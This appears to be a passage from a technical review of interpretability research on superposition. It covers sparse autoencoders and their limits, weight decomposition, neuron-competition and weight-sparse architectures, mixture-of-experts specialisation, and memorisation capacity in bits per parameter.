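If a layer is in superposition, its activations are sparse sums of more directions than it has dimensions, and an SAE is designed to find such sums. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained the SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied a 4,096-entry dictionary in detail.

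They argued that the typical entry was interpretable, and that several entries had specific effects on the model's output and matched no single neuron. SAE training uses only the activations, so the effects on the output are a partly independent check. They also deliberately chose a simple encoder, because a more powerful method might recover features that the model's own layers could not read, as compressed sensing can.

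An SAE can find more meaningful entries than neurons even in a layer with no superposition, so finding eight times as many entries as neurons, most of them meaningful, is weaker evidence for superposition than it looked. In the compositional code from the first section, with ten colour neurons and ten shape neurons, an SAE could represent a red circle with one entry for "red" and one for "circle", each with strength 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. Or it could use a single "red circle" entry, whose direction lies halfway between the two neurons. That entry needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$.

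With room for 100 entries, the SAE would therefore have a lower loss if it gave every coloured shape its own entry. Each entry would have a clear label and none would match a neuron, although the layer represents 20 features in 20 dimensions. Superposition predicts more interpretable entries than neurons, but the sparsity penalty can also produce this result without superposition.

### Millions of entries in Claude 3 Sonnet

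*Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, applied the method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained three dictionaries and counted an entry as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Active at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

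Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations.

The researchers asked whether an entry's concept is present when the entry is active, and whether changing the entry's strength changes the model's behaviour accordingly. To answer the first question, they had Claude 3 Opus rate texts that activated the entry from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (a clean match). They demonstrated this test on four entries chosen for their straightforward meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain science, and scored a random sample of entries separately.

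Some of the results are hard to explain as artefacts of the training text. The bridge entry also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Other entries responded to the same concept in several languages, or to both insecure code and abstract discussions of security flaws. So the SAE detected something that the model's activations have in common across these inputs. This is good evidence for the individual directions, but little evidence of how many features the layer has.

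### Why counting entries doesn't count features

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues described the same 512 neurons with as few as 512 entries and as many as 131,072, and the method doesn't determine which number is right. Dead entries don't set a limit either, because the number of live entries in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet was still rising at the largest size. Some entries that look dead may also be rare, since an entry for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually look dead in a sample of 10 million.

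Larger dictionaries find rarer concepts, but they also replace broad entries with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. One quantity can become many entries. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the character count is represented along a single curve, and ten learned features covered overlapping stretches of it. A larger dictionary could divide the curve into shorter stretches without any change in how the model counts.

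Absorption is a related failure, in which a general entry does not activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific entry covers them instead. Suppose the activation for "December" is the sum of a "month" direction and a "December" direction at right angles to it. As with the red circle, one combined entry has a lower penalty than two separate ones. The "month" entry may then be inactive on December but still respond to the other eleven months. Someone who used it to detect months would miss every December, and examining its strongest activations would not reveal the gap.

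The dictionary also depends on the random values training starts from. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features (cited in Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). If two dictionaries of the same size differ, at most one of them can list exactly the features the network uses.

Splitting features makes the count too high and missing rare ones makes it too low, so the 11.7 million live entries are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of features in that layer.

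### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and activated an average of 20 at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (one found 3 of 3,200), while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them the most common features.

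This proves that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong dictionary. But the layer is extremely crowded, so the result is a poor guide to how often that happens in language models. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is about $\sqrt{20}/10$, or 0.45, against a signal of about 1. A readout with a threshold of 0.5 would make roughly 400 false detections on every input. By comparison, the interference was 0.11 in the 4,096-dimensional layer discussed earlier, which had 50 active features.

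The second half of the study used real activations, mainly from Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and dictionaries of 73,728 entries. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn less:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions $d_i$ stayed at their random starting values.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start.
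- In the frozen-encoder version, the patterns $e_i$ stayed random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder could learn.

The soft-frozen version came close to full training on every test. It explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for full training. Given descriptions of its entries, a language model was 88 percent accurate at identifying which texts activated them, compared with 90 percent. It did as well or better than full training on an editing test, in which researchers transfer some entries from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

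The soft-frozen rule keeps each direction near its random start, but still lets it move much closer to a real feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine similarity of 0.02 with any particular feature, and the closest of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. Turning a direction as far as the rule allows can raise this to between 0.6 and 0.7. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore have learned a lot about real features, so its high scores don't show that random directions are just as good as learned ones.

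Comparison with the fully frozen versions is cleaner, and it shows that training clearly helped on two of the tests. The SAE with a frozen decoder explained only 58 percent of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 on editing. Both scored 0.70 on a test of how well the single best entry detects a concept such as sentiment. That test uses only the strengths $f_i$, which come from the encoder, and the encoder in the frozen-decoder version was trained normally.

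The frozen encoder's results are more worrying. Its entries responded to random patterns, yet the best one detected a concept with 65 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. About 30 percent of its entries had descriptions that scored above 0.7. With tens of thousands of entries, some will fit a concept by chance, so a few striking entries are weak evidence that a dictionary is right. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

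### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE that explains 65 percent of the variance leaves up to 35 percent unexplained. To find out how much the remainder matters, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure the loss. They often report the result as "loss recovered":

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

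Here $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after setting the whole layer to zero. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argued that this measure makes SAEs look much better than they are. One reply gives an example in which the model has a loss of 2, the SAE raises it to 3, and removing the layer raises it to 13. The SAE recovers 91 percent of the loss, but the model typically gives the correct token only 37 percent of the probability it did before.

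Bushnaq prefers to measure an SAE's error by how much compute it would take to train a model that performs as well as the one with the SAE inserted. Late in training, large amounts of compute produce small improvements, so a small rise in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute. By this measure, a model with a single SAE in its residual stream usually performs only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was 10 percent of the original compute, for an SAE with 16 million entries in one layer of GPT-4. Studying a circuit across several layers takes several SAEs, and their errors may add up.

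This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete account of a model. The dictionary could still have more than a tenth of the features, because an SAE that contained every feature but made each one slightly too weak would also raise the loss. Bushnaq also points out that perfect reconstruction proves nothing by itself, since a list of the layer's own coordinates achieves it.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) made small changes to the model's weights after inserting the SAE, which cut the resulting rise in loss by 30 to 55 percent. The remaining rise of 0.01 to 0.17 lowers the probability of the correct token by 1 to 16 percent. However, the SAE then describes a slightly different model from the one the researchers set out to explain.

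### Where dictionaries help

In reply to Bushnaq, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed that SAEs can be useful despite this loss and suggested judging them by how much they help with practical tasks. Shi and colleagues also conclude that the features SAEs recover are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings.

The results on practical tasks are mixed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found entries for deception, flattery, bias and backdoors in code, and changed Claude's behaviour by changing their strengths. But *Methodological disaster zone*, a blog post hosted by Stanford, notes that SAEs do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts.

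These findings are compatible if dictionaries are mainly useful for exploration. When a researcher already knows the concept, labelled examples provide more information about it than a dictionary built without them, so a probe or a difference of averages has an advantage. A dictionary helps when nobody knows what to look for. Missing or split entries then do limited harm, as long as researchers use other methods to test any features they discover. Such entries do much more harm if the aim is to guarantee that a model contains no dangerous feature.

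Cammarata would rather study the neurons than use a dictionary. The circuit comparison by Arora and colleagues supports this for MLP blocks, where neurons did about as well as SAE entries. It does not provide a similar alternative to dictionaries for the residual stream, whose individual coordinates mean little.

### Features that don't fit in one dictionary

Bushnaq's objection is more basic and would apply even to an SAE with no reconstruction error. A model might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space, with one dimension for each attribute, such as size or furriness. The vector for "elephant" would be a particular combination of these attributes. Some of the model's circuits would use the elephant direction to retrieve facts about elephants. Others would use the furriness direction to determine which animals someone with allergies should avoid.

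The model uses both the animals and the attributes as features, and a weighted sum of the activations can read each one. But the activation vector already equals the sum of the animals, and also the sum of the attributes, so adding all 1,050 features would count everything twice. A dictionary of only animals makes the allergy circuit appear to depend on hundreds of entries, while a dictionary of only attributes makes every fact about elephants appear to depend on 50. Halving all the strengths corrects the sum, but makes both kinds of circuit look complicated.

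One commenter replied that the attributes are the real features here, because this model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes. That is a reasonable definition if a feature has to vary freely. Bushnaq answered that the elephant direction is still special, because part of the network reads it, and a description in attributes alone would hide that. They disagree about whether to define features by the activations or by the circuits that read them. If features are defined by the circuits, researchers should start from the weights.

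### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this with VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), the method behind Linsefors's fourth argument against superposition in MLP neurons. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece measures its input's component along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms that share neurons.

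A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so VPD looks for a split in which the model needs few pieces on any token. A helper network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. VPD then weakens the pieces with low importance, both by random amounts and by amounts an optimiser chooses to change the model's output as much as possible. Training adjusts the pieces and the estimates until this weakening has little effect on the output. Separate penalties keep the number of important pieces small and discourage pieces that combine several functions.

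Testing many combinations prevents the splitting that affects SAEs. Suppose VPD replaced one mechanism with ten narrow copies and marked only one as important on each token. Removing the other nine together would not harm the prediction, but many of the tests leave some of them partly on, and their extra output would spoil it.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers, each with 3,072 MLP neurons. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use, with about 205 needed per token. In a separate comparison, they varied the number allowed by a factor of eight, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate MLP blocks, used nearly every entry at both sizes tested. VPD's count therefore depends much less on the number the researcher allows, although it still depends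 on the penalties.

With all the subcomponents switched on, VPD's reconstruction performs as well as the original model did after 82 percent of its training. With only the important ones on, it performs as well as the model did after 8 to 12 percent, depending on the cutoff. The result for the SAE in GPT-4 is similar, but that SAE replaced the activations of only one layer, while VPD replaced all 24 weight matrices in its model's four layers. The comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size.

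An editing experiment gives some evidence that the subcomponents' labels describe what they do. The researchers found a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as a colon, and changed its output direction to favour the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than this edit, and the researchers say they picked a task that suited their method.

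### Fewer components than neurons

The four MLP blocks have 12,288 neurons in total, more than all the subcomponents in use, including the many in attention. In the second layer, 848 subcomponents are in use, with 386 in the attention matrices and 462 in the two matrices of the MLP block, which has 3,072 neurons.

If the block computed thousands of unrelated functions by sharing neurons, each function's output would have to pass through $W_2$ and would normally need its own piece of that matrix. VPD could have split $W_2$ into more pieces than the block has neurons, but it did not. This is the best direct evidence so far for Linsefors's view that MLP neurons are not in superposition. Linsefors is also an author of the VPD paper.

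A subcomponent counts as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million, so the count would leave out a mechanism that matters on one token in ten million. This matters because, according to the theory, rare features are the ones that should share neurons. VPD may also have missed many mechanisms, since performance drops a lot when only the important subcomponents are used.

VPD can also merge mechanisms that it should separate. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an artificial network in which 64 circuits share 21 neurons per layer. Groups of eight circuits add up to a single subcomponent of the form $u v^\top$, so VPD could return eight subcomponents instead of 64. In some real decompositions, they saw signs of subcomponents with two unrelated functions, one for positive inputs and one for negative. The penalty on frequently used subcomponents is meant to split these, but nobody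 knows how often it succeeds.

A low subcomponent count doesn't mean that each neuron has its own function. The block has 462 subcomponents and 3,072 neurons, so either most of the neurons do very little or many subcomponents involve several neurons at once. In the second case, the block would have a distributed code without superposition, and labelling its neurons one at a time would miss the groups that work together.

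## Networks trained to keep features or circuits apart

Researchers can also test whether networks benefit from sharing neurons across features or circuits by changing the architecture or training to make such sharing hard, then measuring how much performance drops. If sharing lets a network do more with the same number of neurons, the restricted network should do worse than an unrestricted one of the same size. If it does equally well, either sharing helped little or the network learned to share neurons despite the restriction. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the restriction can also make training less efficient for reasons unrelated to sharing.

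The restrictions differ in what they make local. Some allow only a few neurons to be active on each input, some limit each neuron to a few connections, and some divide the network into modules and run only a few of them. A network can be local in one of these respects and not in the others. For example, a neuron that is rarely active can still read from every coordinate of the residual stream, and a module that runs on few tokens can mix features or circuits as much as an ordinary MLP block does.

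### Competition between neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons of each MLP block compete. They replaced the usual activation function with one they called SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fraction is close to 1 for a neuron whose input is much larger than all the others, and small for the rest, so SoLU leaves a feature with its own neuron almost unchanged and shrinks a distributed one. Suppose a block has four neurons, and a feature gives one of them an input of 4 and the others 0. SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the feature is instead spread evenly across the four neurons, as a vector of the same length, SoLU turns (2, 2, 2, 2) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is a quarter as long.

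Models with SoLU performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. The researchers then added a layer norm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, after SoLU, and this eliminated the performance loss. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the new models performed like ordinary models between 5 percent smaller and 5 percent larger.

The layer norm also weakens the restriction. The sum in SoLU's denominator shrinks every neuron in the block by the same factor, and the layer norm's rescaling cancels that factor. A distributed feature can therefore regain its strength whenever no single neuron dominates. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand texts that activated a neuron for the words "left" and "right". After the layer norm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result is what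 one would expect if distributed features were passing through as small activations. Barez and colleagues see this as a reason to restrict the whole network rather than one operation.

Elhage and colleagues considered the recovery in performance circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance returned when distributed features could pass through again. But they had first tried the layer norm because they thought it might fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, and it may have done that too. The 30 to 50 percent penalty therefore includes both the loss from keeping features from sharing neurons and any harm SoLU did to training. An operation that kept the scale steady without enlarging weak patterns could separate these two effects.

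SoLU made neurons easier to label. Raters who didn't know which model a neuron came from spent one or two minutes checking whether a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35 to 60 percent. A 16-layer model with the extra layer norm but without SoLU fell about halfway between, so competition between neurons may not explain the whole gain. The researchers later became more pessimistic about this test because it covers only strong activations. This is a particular problem for SoLU, which may push distributed features into weak activations.

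### Few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept usually shrank over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations mildly, keeping the largest quarter at various points in the network.

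When a network is allowed only a few nonzero weights, a distributed code uses up many of them. A neuron that writes a concept to 50 coordinates of the residual stream needs 50 nonzero weights, and a neuron that reads it back needs about as many. If each concept has its own coordinate, each of these neurons needs only one. The restriction also gives the stream's axes a meaning they lack in ordinary models, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

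To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used an optimiser to search for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, or about 86 percent probability for the right answer on a typical example. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same loss on its training text. Removing the circuits from the sparse models severely damaged performance on the tasks.

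Part of that factor of 16 may come from how the study defines a circuit. Its units include individual coordinates of the residual stream as well as neurons, and counting such coordinates made the circuits of dense models look large until Arora and colleagues counted MLP activations instead. The sparse models still have an advantage over Arora's circuits because their connections are few enough to trace by hand.

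This training can produce simple circuits, such as the one for quotation marks. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them.

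The researchers used a circuit for nested lists to predict a mistake the model would make. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. A long list should dilute that average, causing the model to treat the list as flat and close one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is strong evidence that the explanation is right, and the shared failure suggests that dense models may use a similar method for this task.

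*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights rather than only hand-picked circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But Gao and colleagues found that in their harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful even when connections are scarce, or that their models, with widths in the thousands, were too narrow to give every concept its own unit.

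Connections between tokens can be sparse too. Barez and colleagues describe work by Draye and others, who fine-tuned a trained language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens. Performance stayed close to the original, which suggests that many attention connections were redundant. This form of locality restricts where information comes from, not how many features share a neuron, so we can infer little about superposition from the small loss in performance.

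### What the extra compute pays for

Weight sparsity makes computation more local, but weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of that extra compute could come from multiplying by zeros.

Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the other units. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so it is usually faster to multiply the whole matrix, zeros included. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the chip then performs 1,000 multiplications for each one that affects the result.

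Suppose such a model needs 1,000 times the compute of an equally good dense model for this reason alone. The two models would then have the same number of nonzero weights, so the sparse model would keep its circuits apart without extra nonzero weights, though with many more neurons. We would expect this if a dense network fits the circuits of a wider, sparser network into fewer neurons. If the sparse model needed only 100 times the compute, it would have a tenth as many nonzero weights as the dense one.

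The real comparison is more complicated, because the models vary in sparsity and the training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Still, the compute ratio is a poor measure of the benefit of superposition. A better measure would compare how many neurons and nonzero weights sparse and dense models need to reach the same loss.

Gao and colleagues argue that better hardware would help only partly, because a chip that routes each weight separately needs extra space for wiring and so could never match the density of one built for solid blocks of weights. They consider weight-sparse models unlikely to reach the ability of the best dense ones. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model,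 the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect, and they describe these results as preliminary.

### Separate modules

Mixture-of-experts models are already local in one sense, because only a few experts process each token. Developers use this design to save compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, stores about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion on each token. Whether dividing a network into experts seems to hurt performance depends on which dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) it is compared with. If both models use the same number of parameters per token, the mixture has many more in total, so its good performance doesn't show that locality is harmless. A dense model with the same total number of parameters uses more of them on each token than the mixture does.

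Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, compared small networks of equal total size on the reconstruction task from *Toy Models of Superposition*. One was a dense network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and the others were mixtures that divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other. The mixtures represented fewer features per dimension than the dense network, and their loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 higher. With more experts, most of this difference in loss disappeared.

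This measures the tradeoff directly, and it agrees with the theory that sharing dimensions lowers the loss. The trend in features per dimension is less certain. The paper defines this measure as an average over experts, weighted by the router, then divided by the number of experts active at once. The number of active experts rose from one to five as the total number of experts grew, so the division could explain some of the apparent drop in superposition.

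In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 large language models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, code and LaTeX formatting. They trained probes on between 1 and 64 neurons from either a dense MLP block or a single expert in a mixture-of-experts model, and matched most of the models by active parameters. The probes did better on experts, and the gap was largest when they could use only one neuron. In one comparison between models of roughly the same total size, OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, beat OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion.

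These results are weaker evidence for separate features than they appear. The probes for each expert used only the tokens that the router sent to it, and sorting tokens beforehand can make neurons look selective, as described earlier. Herbst and colleagues also reported the best result for each concept. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, so it had 1,024 chances to produce a good probe, compared with 32 for the dense model. The probes also don't test whether a neuron responds to only one concept, so a neuron that predicts LaTeX well may respond to other things too. A fairer comparison would use the same tokens for both models and count an expert's neurons as inactive on tokens the router didn't send to it.

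### What an expert specialises in

If experts kept features apart completely, each would have a coherent function. Herbst and colleagues had a language model label hundreds of experts, and most labels were accurate enough for a second model to use them to identify matching texts. The labels usually described narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than whole subjects like biology.

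Other studies found much more mixing within experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) used features from sparse autoencoders to predict which tokens the router sends to each expert. It sorted these features into about 50 groups by similarity. The features that predicted routing to a typical expert fell into about 11 of these groups, in both OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) also found that single experts respond to unrelated concepts. The sequence of experts a token passes through was more specific, and could distinguish colons with different grammatical roles.

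The choice of texts may explain much of the disagreement. Herbst and colleagues based each label on the 20 texts in which the expert had its largest effect on the residual stream, while *RouterInterp* tried to explain the router's choices in general. An expert could have one clear function when its effect is strongest and many smaller ones otherwise, like the neurons in the small networks described earlier that had one strong feature and several weak ones.

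The neurons inside an expert may also specialise separately. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons in six models by how much they added to the residual stream on text from subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code, and kept the top 6.25 percent in each layer. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples on different subjects shared 15 to 24 percent. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6 percent.

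The router alone can't explain this pattern. When Zhou and colleagues held the number of neurons from each expert fixed, the overlap within a subject was still 22 to 40 percentage points higher than if the neurons had been chosen at random. So experts serve several subjects but often use different neurons for each. The study didn't include dense models, so it doesn't show that dividing a network into experts causes its neurons to specialise. Neurons in an ordinary MLP block might specialise by subject in the same way.

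### How the price changes with size

SoLU without the layer norm hurt performance more in larger models, and the version with the layer norm helped less. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, 42 percent of neurons passed the raters' test, compared with 33 percent in the ordinary model. The raters judged 60 neurons from each, so the gap could easily be chance. Neurons in large models may represent ideas that take more than two minutes to recognise, or SoLU may work less well in those models.

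Weight sparsity scales better in one respect. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its loss fell and its circuits got smaller. The extra zeros help because they give the network more places to put each nonzero weight. Specifying the position of a nonzero weight takes about 4.7 bits if one weight in 10 is nonzero, and about 11.4 bits if one in 1,000 is. When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. The researchers could not yet keep the circuits small beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

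Herbst and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models that use a smaller share of their experts had cleaner neurons. Single-neuron probes did better in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent of its experts on each token, than in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25 percent. But these models also differ in size and training data, and choosing the best of many small experts favours the sparser model.

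The choice of training text may matter as much as size. Sharing should help most when a network has to represent very many rare features. Gao and colleagues trained on Python code, much of it deliberately simple and repetitive. A model that also has to learn millions of rarely mentioned people and places might lose much more performance by keeping its circuits apart.

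## How capacity grows with the size of trained models

Earlier sections describe calculations of what could fit into a layer of a given width. Researchers have mostly measured what trained models hold by counting the bits of information that the weights store about the training data. This differs from counting features, since many facts can use the same feature.

### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender at random, so a model could learn these facts only by storing them. The facts contain about 47.6 bits of information per person, and the name adds a few more.

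The probability a model gives to the right answer shows how much it has stored. For example, there were 200 possible birth cities, so a model that is certain of the right one has stored $\log_2 200$, or 7.6 bits. If it gives the right city a probability of one half, it has stored 6.6 bits, and if it gives all 200 the same probability, it has stored nothing.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored up to about 1 bit per parameter. The model's shape had little effect. With 1,000 appearances, even models with no MLP blocks reached about 2 bits per parameter, so attention weights can store facts too.

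Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences instead of facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits and no pattern to learn. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger datasets. The models memorised small datasets completely, but on larger ones the amount they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 sequences.

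In both studies, the models used only part of the precision of their weights. When Morris and colleagues trained with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights to 8 bits after training with almost no loss of capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

### Why the figures differ

The amount of training probably explains much of the gap. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a model that could hold 36,000 sequences would have been trained on each one more than 50,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that going beyond 1,000 presentations would increase capacity much, but capacity had doubled between 100 and 1,000.

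The studies also count different things. Every token of a random sequence counts towards the total, but the count of 2 bits for biographies leaves out their ordinary English, which the model also has to learn.

The need to store facts in a usable form doesn't seem to explain why they take more space. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the invented people, models could answer questions about the other half. But when each person had only one biography with fixed wording, models memorised the facts without being able to answer such questions, and their capacity was slightly lower.

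Other experiments give different figures. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), two-layer models stored 2.9 bits per parameter when they learned random values for pairs of numbers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted Morris and colleagues' method to random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. Capacity again grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so linear growth seems more reliable than any one constant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two main measurements into a range of 2 to 4 bits, which does not cover all these results.

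A model with 8 billion parameters would have a capacity of 2 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter, or 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. Its weights take up 16 gigabytes when stored at 16 bits each. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of data, which is about 2,000 times the higher capacity estimate.

These totals are extrapolations from much smaller models, and a real model probably stores fewer facts. Many facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in its training text, and much of the rest of the text is useless. Allen-Zhu and Li simulated this useless material by filling seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of people who rarely reappeared. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. It fell only by a factor of two when they marked the useful biographies with a special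 token.

### What a bit count says about locality

The linear growth doesn't show whether storage is local or distributed. If each fact had its own neuron, doubling the neurons in a layer would double both the layer's parameters and the facts it could hold. But the number of facts could also double with the number of weights if each fact were spread over all of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li's version of GPT-2 small has 88 million parameters and 36,864 MLP neurons. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.3 million of the invented people, or 90 for every MLP neuron. That is too many for each person to have a separate neuron, but the model could still have a neuron for each feature, such as the "John" neuron described earlier.

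Mixture-of-experts models provide more direct evidence that a network can keep facts in separate modules with little loss of capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li divided each MLP block into 32 experts and sent each token to only one of them, so the model used 8.8 percent of its parameters on any token. Its capacity per parameter, counting all the experts, fell by a factor of only 1.3. Many facts may still share the neurons within a module, however.

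A fact may depend on several layers. Allen-Zhu and Li report that removing the last layer of a model near its capacity can destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge, but they call the finding preliminary and left the experiment out of the paper. The finding also reveals little about how many neurons a fact uses within each layer, because a fact could use one neuron in each of several layers and still disappear when any of those layers is removed.

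### Why overlap could make loss fall with width

A language model's prediction loss falls with its size along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition is an important reason for this. They used the reconstruction network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, but made some features more common than others.

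Suppose first that the network gives each of the $m$ most common features its own dimension and ignores the rest. Its loss then comes from the ignored features, so it depends on how common they are. If the feature with rank $i$ has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss is

$$L \propto \sum_{i>m} \frac{1}{i^{\alpha}} \propto \frac{1}{m^{\alpha-1}}$$

Now suppose the network represents every feature, with overlapping directions. Its loss comes mainly from interference, and the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap is about $1/m$, as an earlier section showed, so

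$$L \propto \frac{1}{m}$$

Widening a model lowers the loss by very different amounts in the two cases. Suppose there are 50,000 features and the frequency of the $i$-th most common one is proportional to $1/i$, which is roughly true of the tokens in a language model. Widening the layer from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions then lowers the loss by 18 percent if each represented feature has its own dimension, and by 50 percent if all the features overlap.

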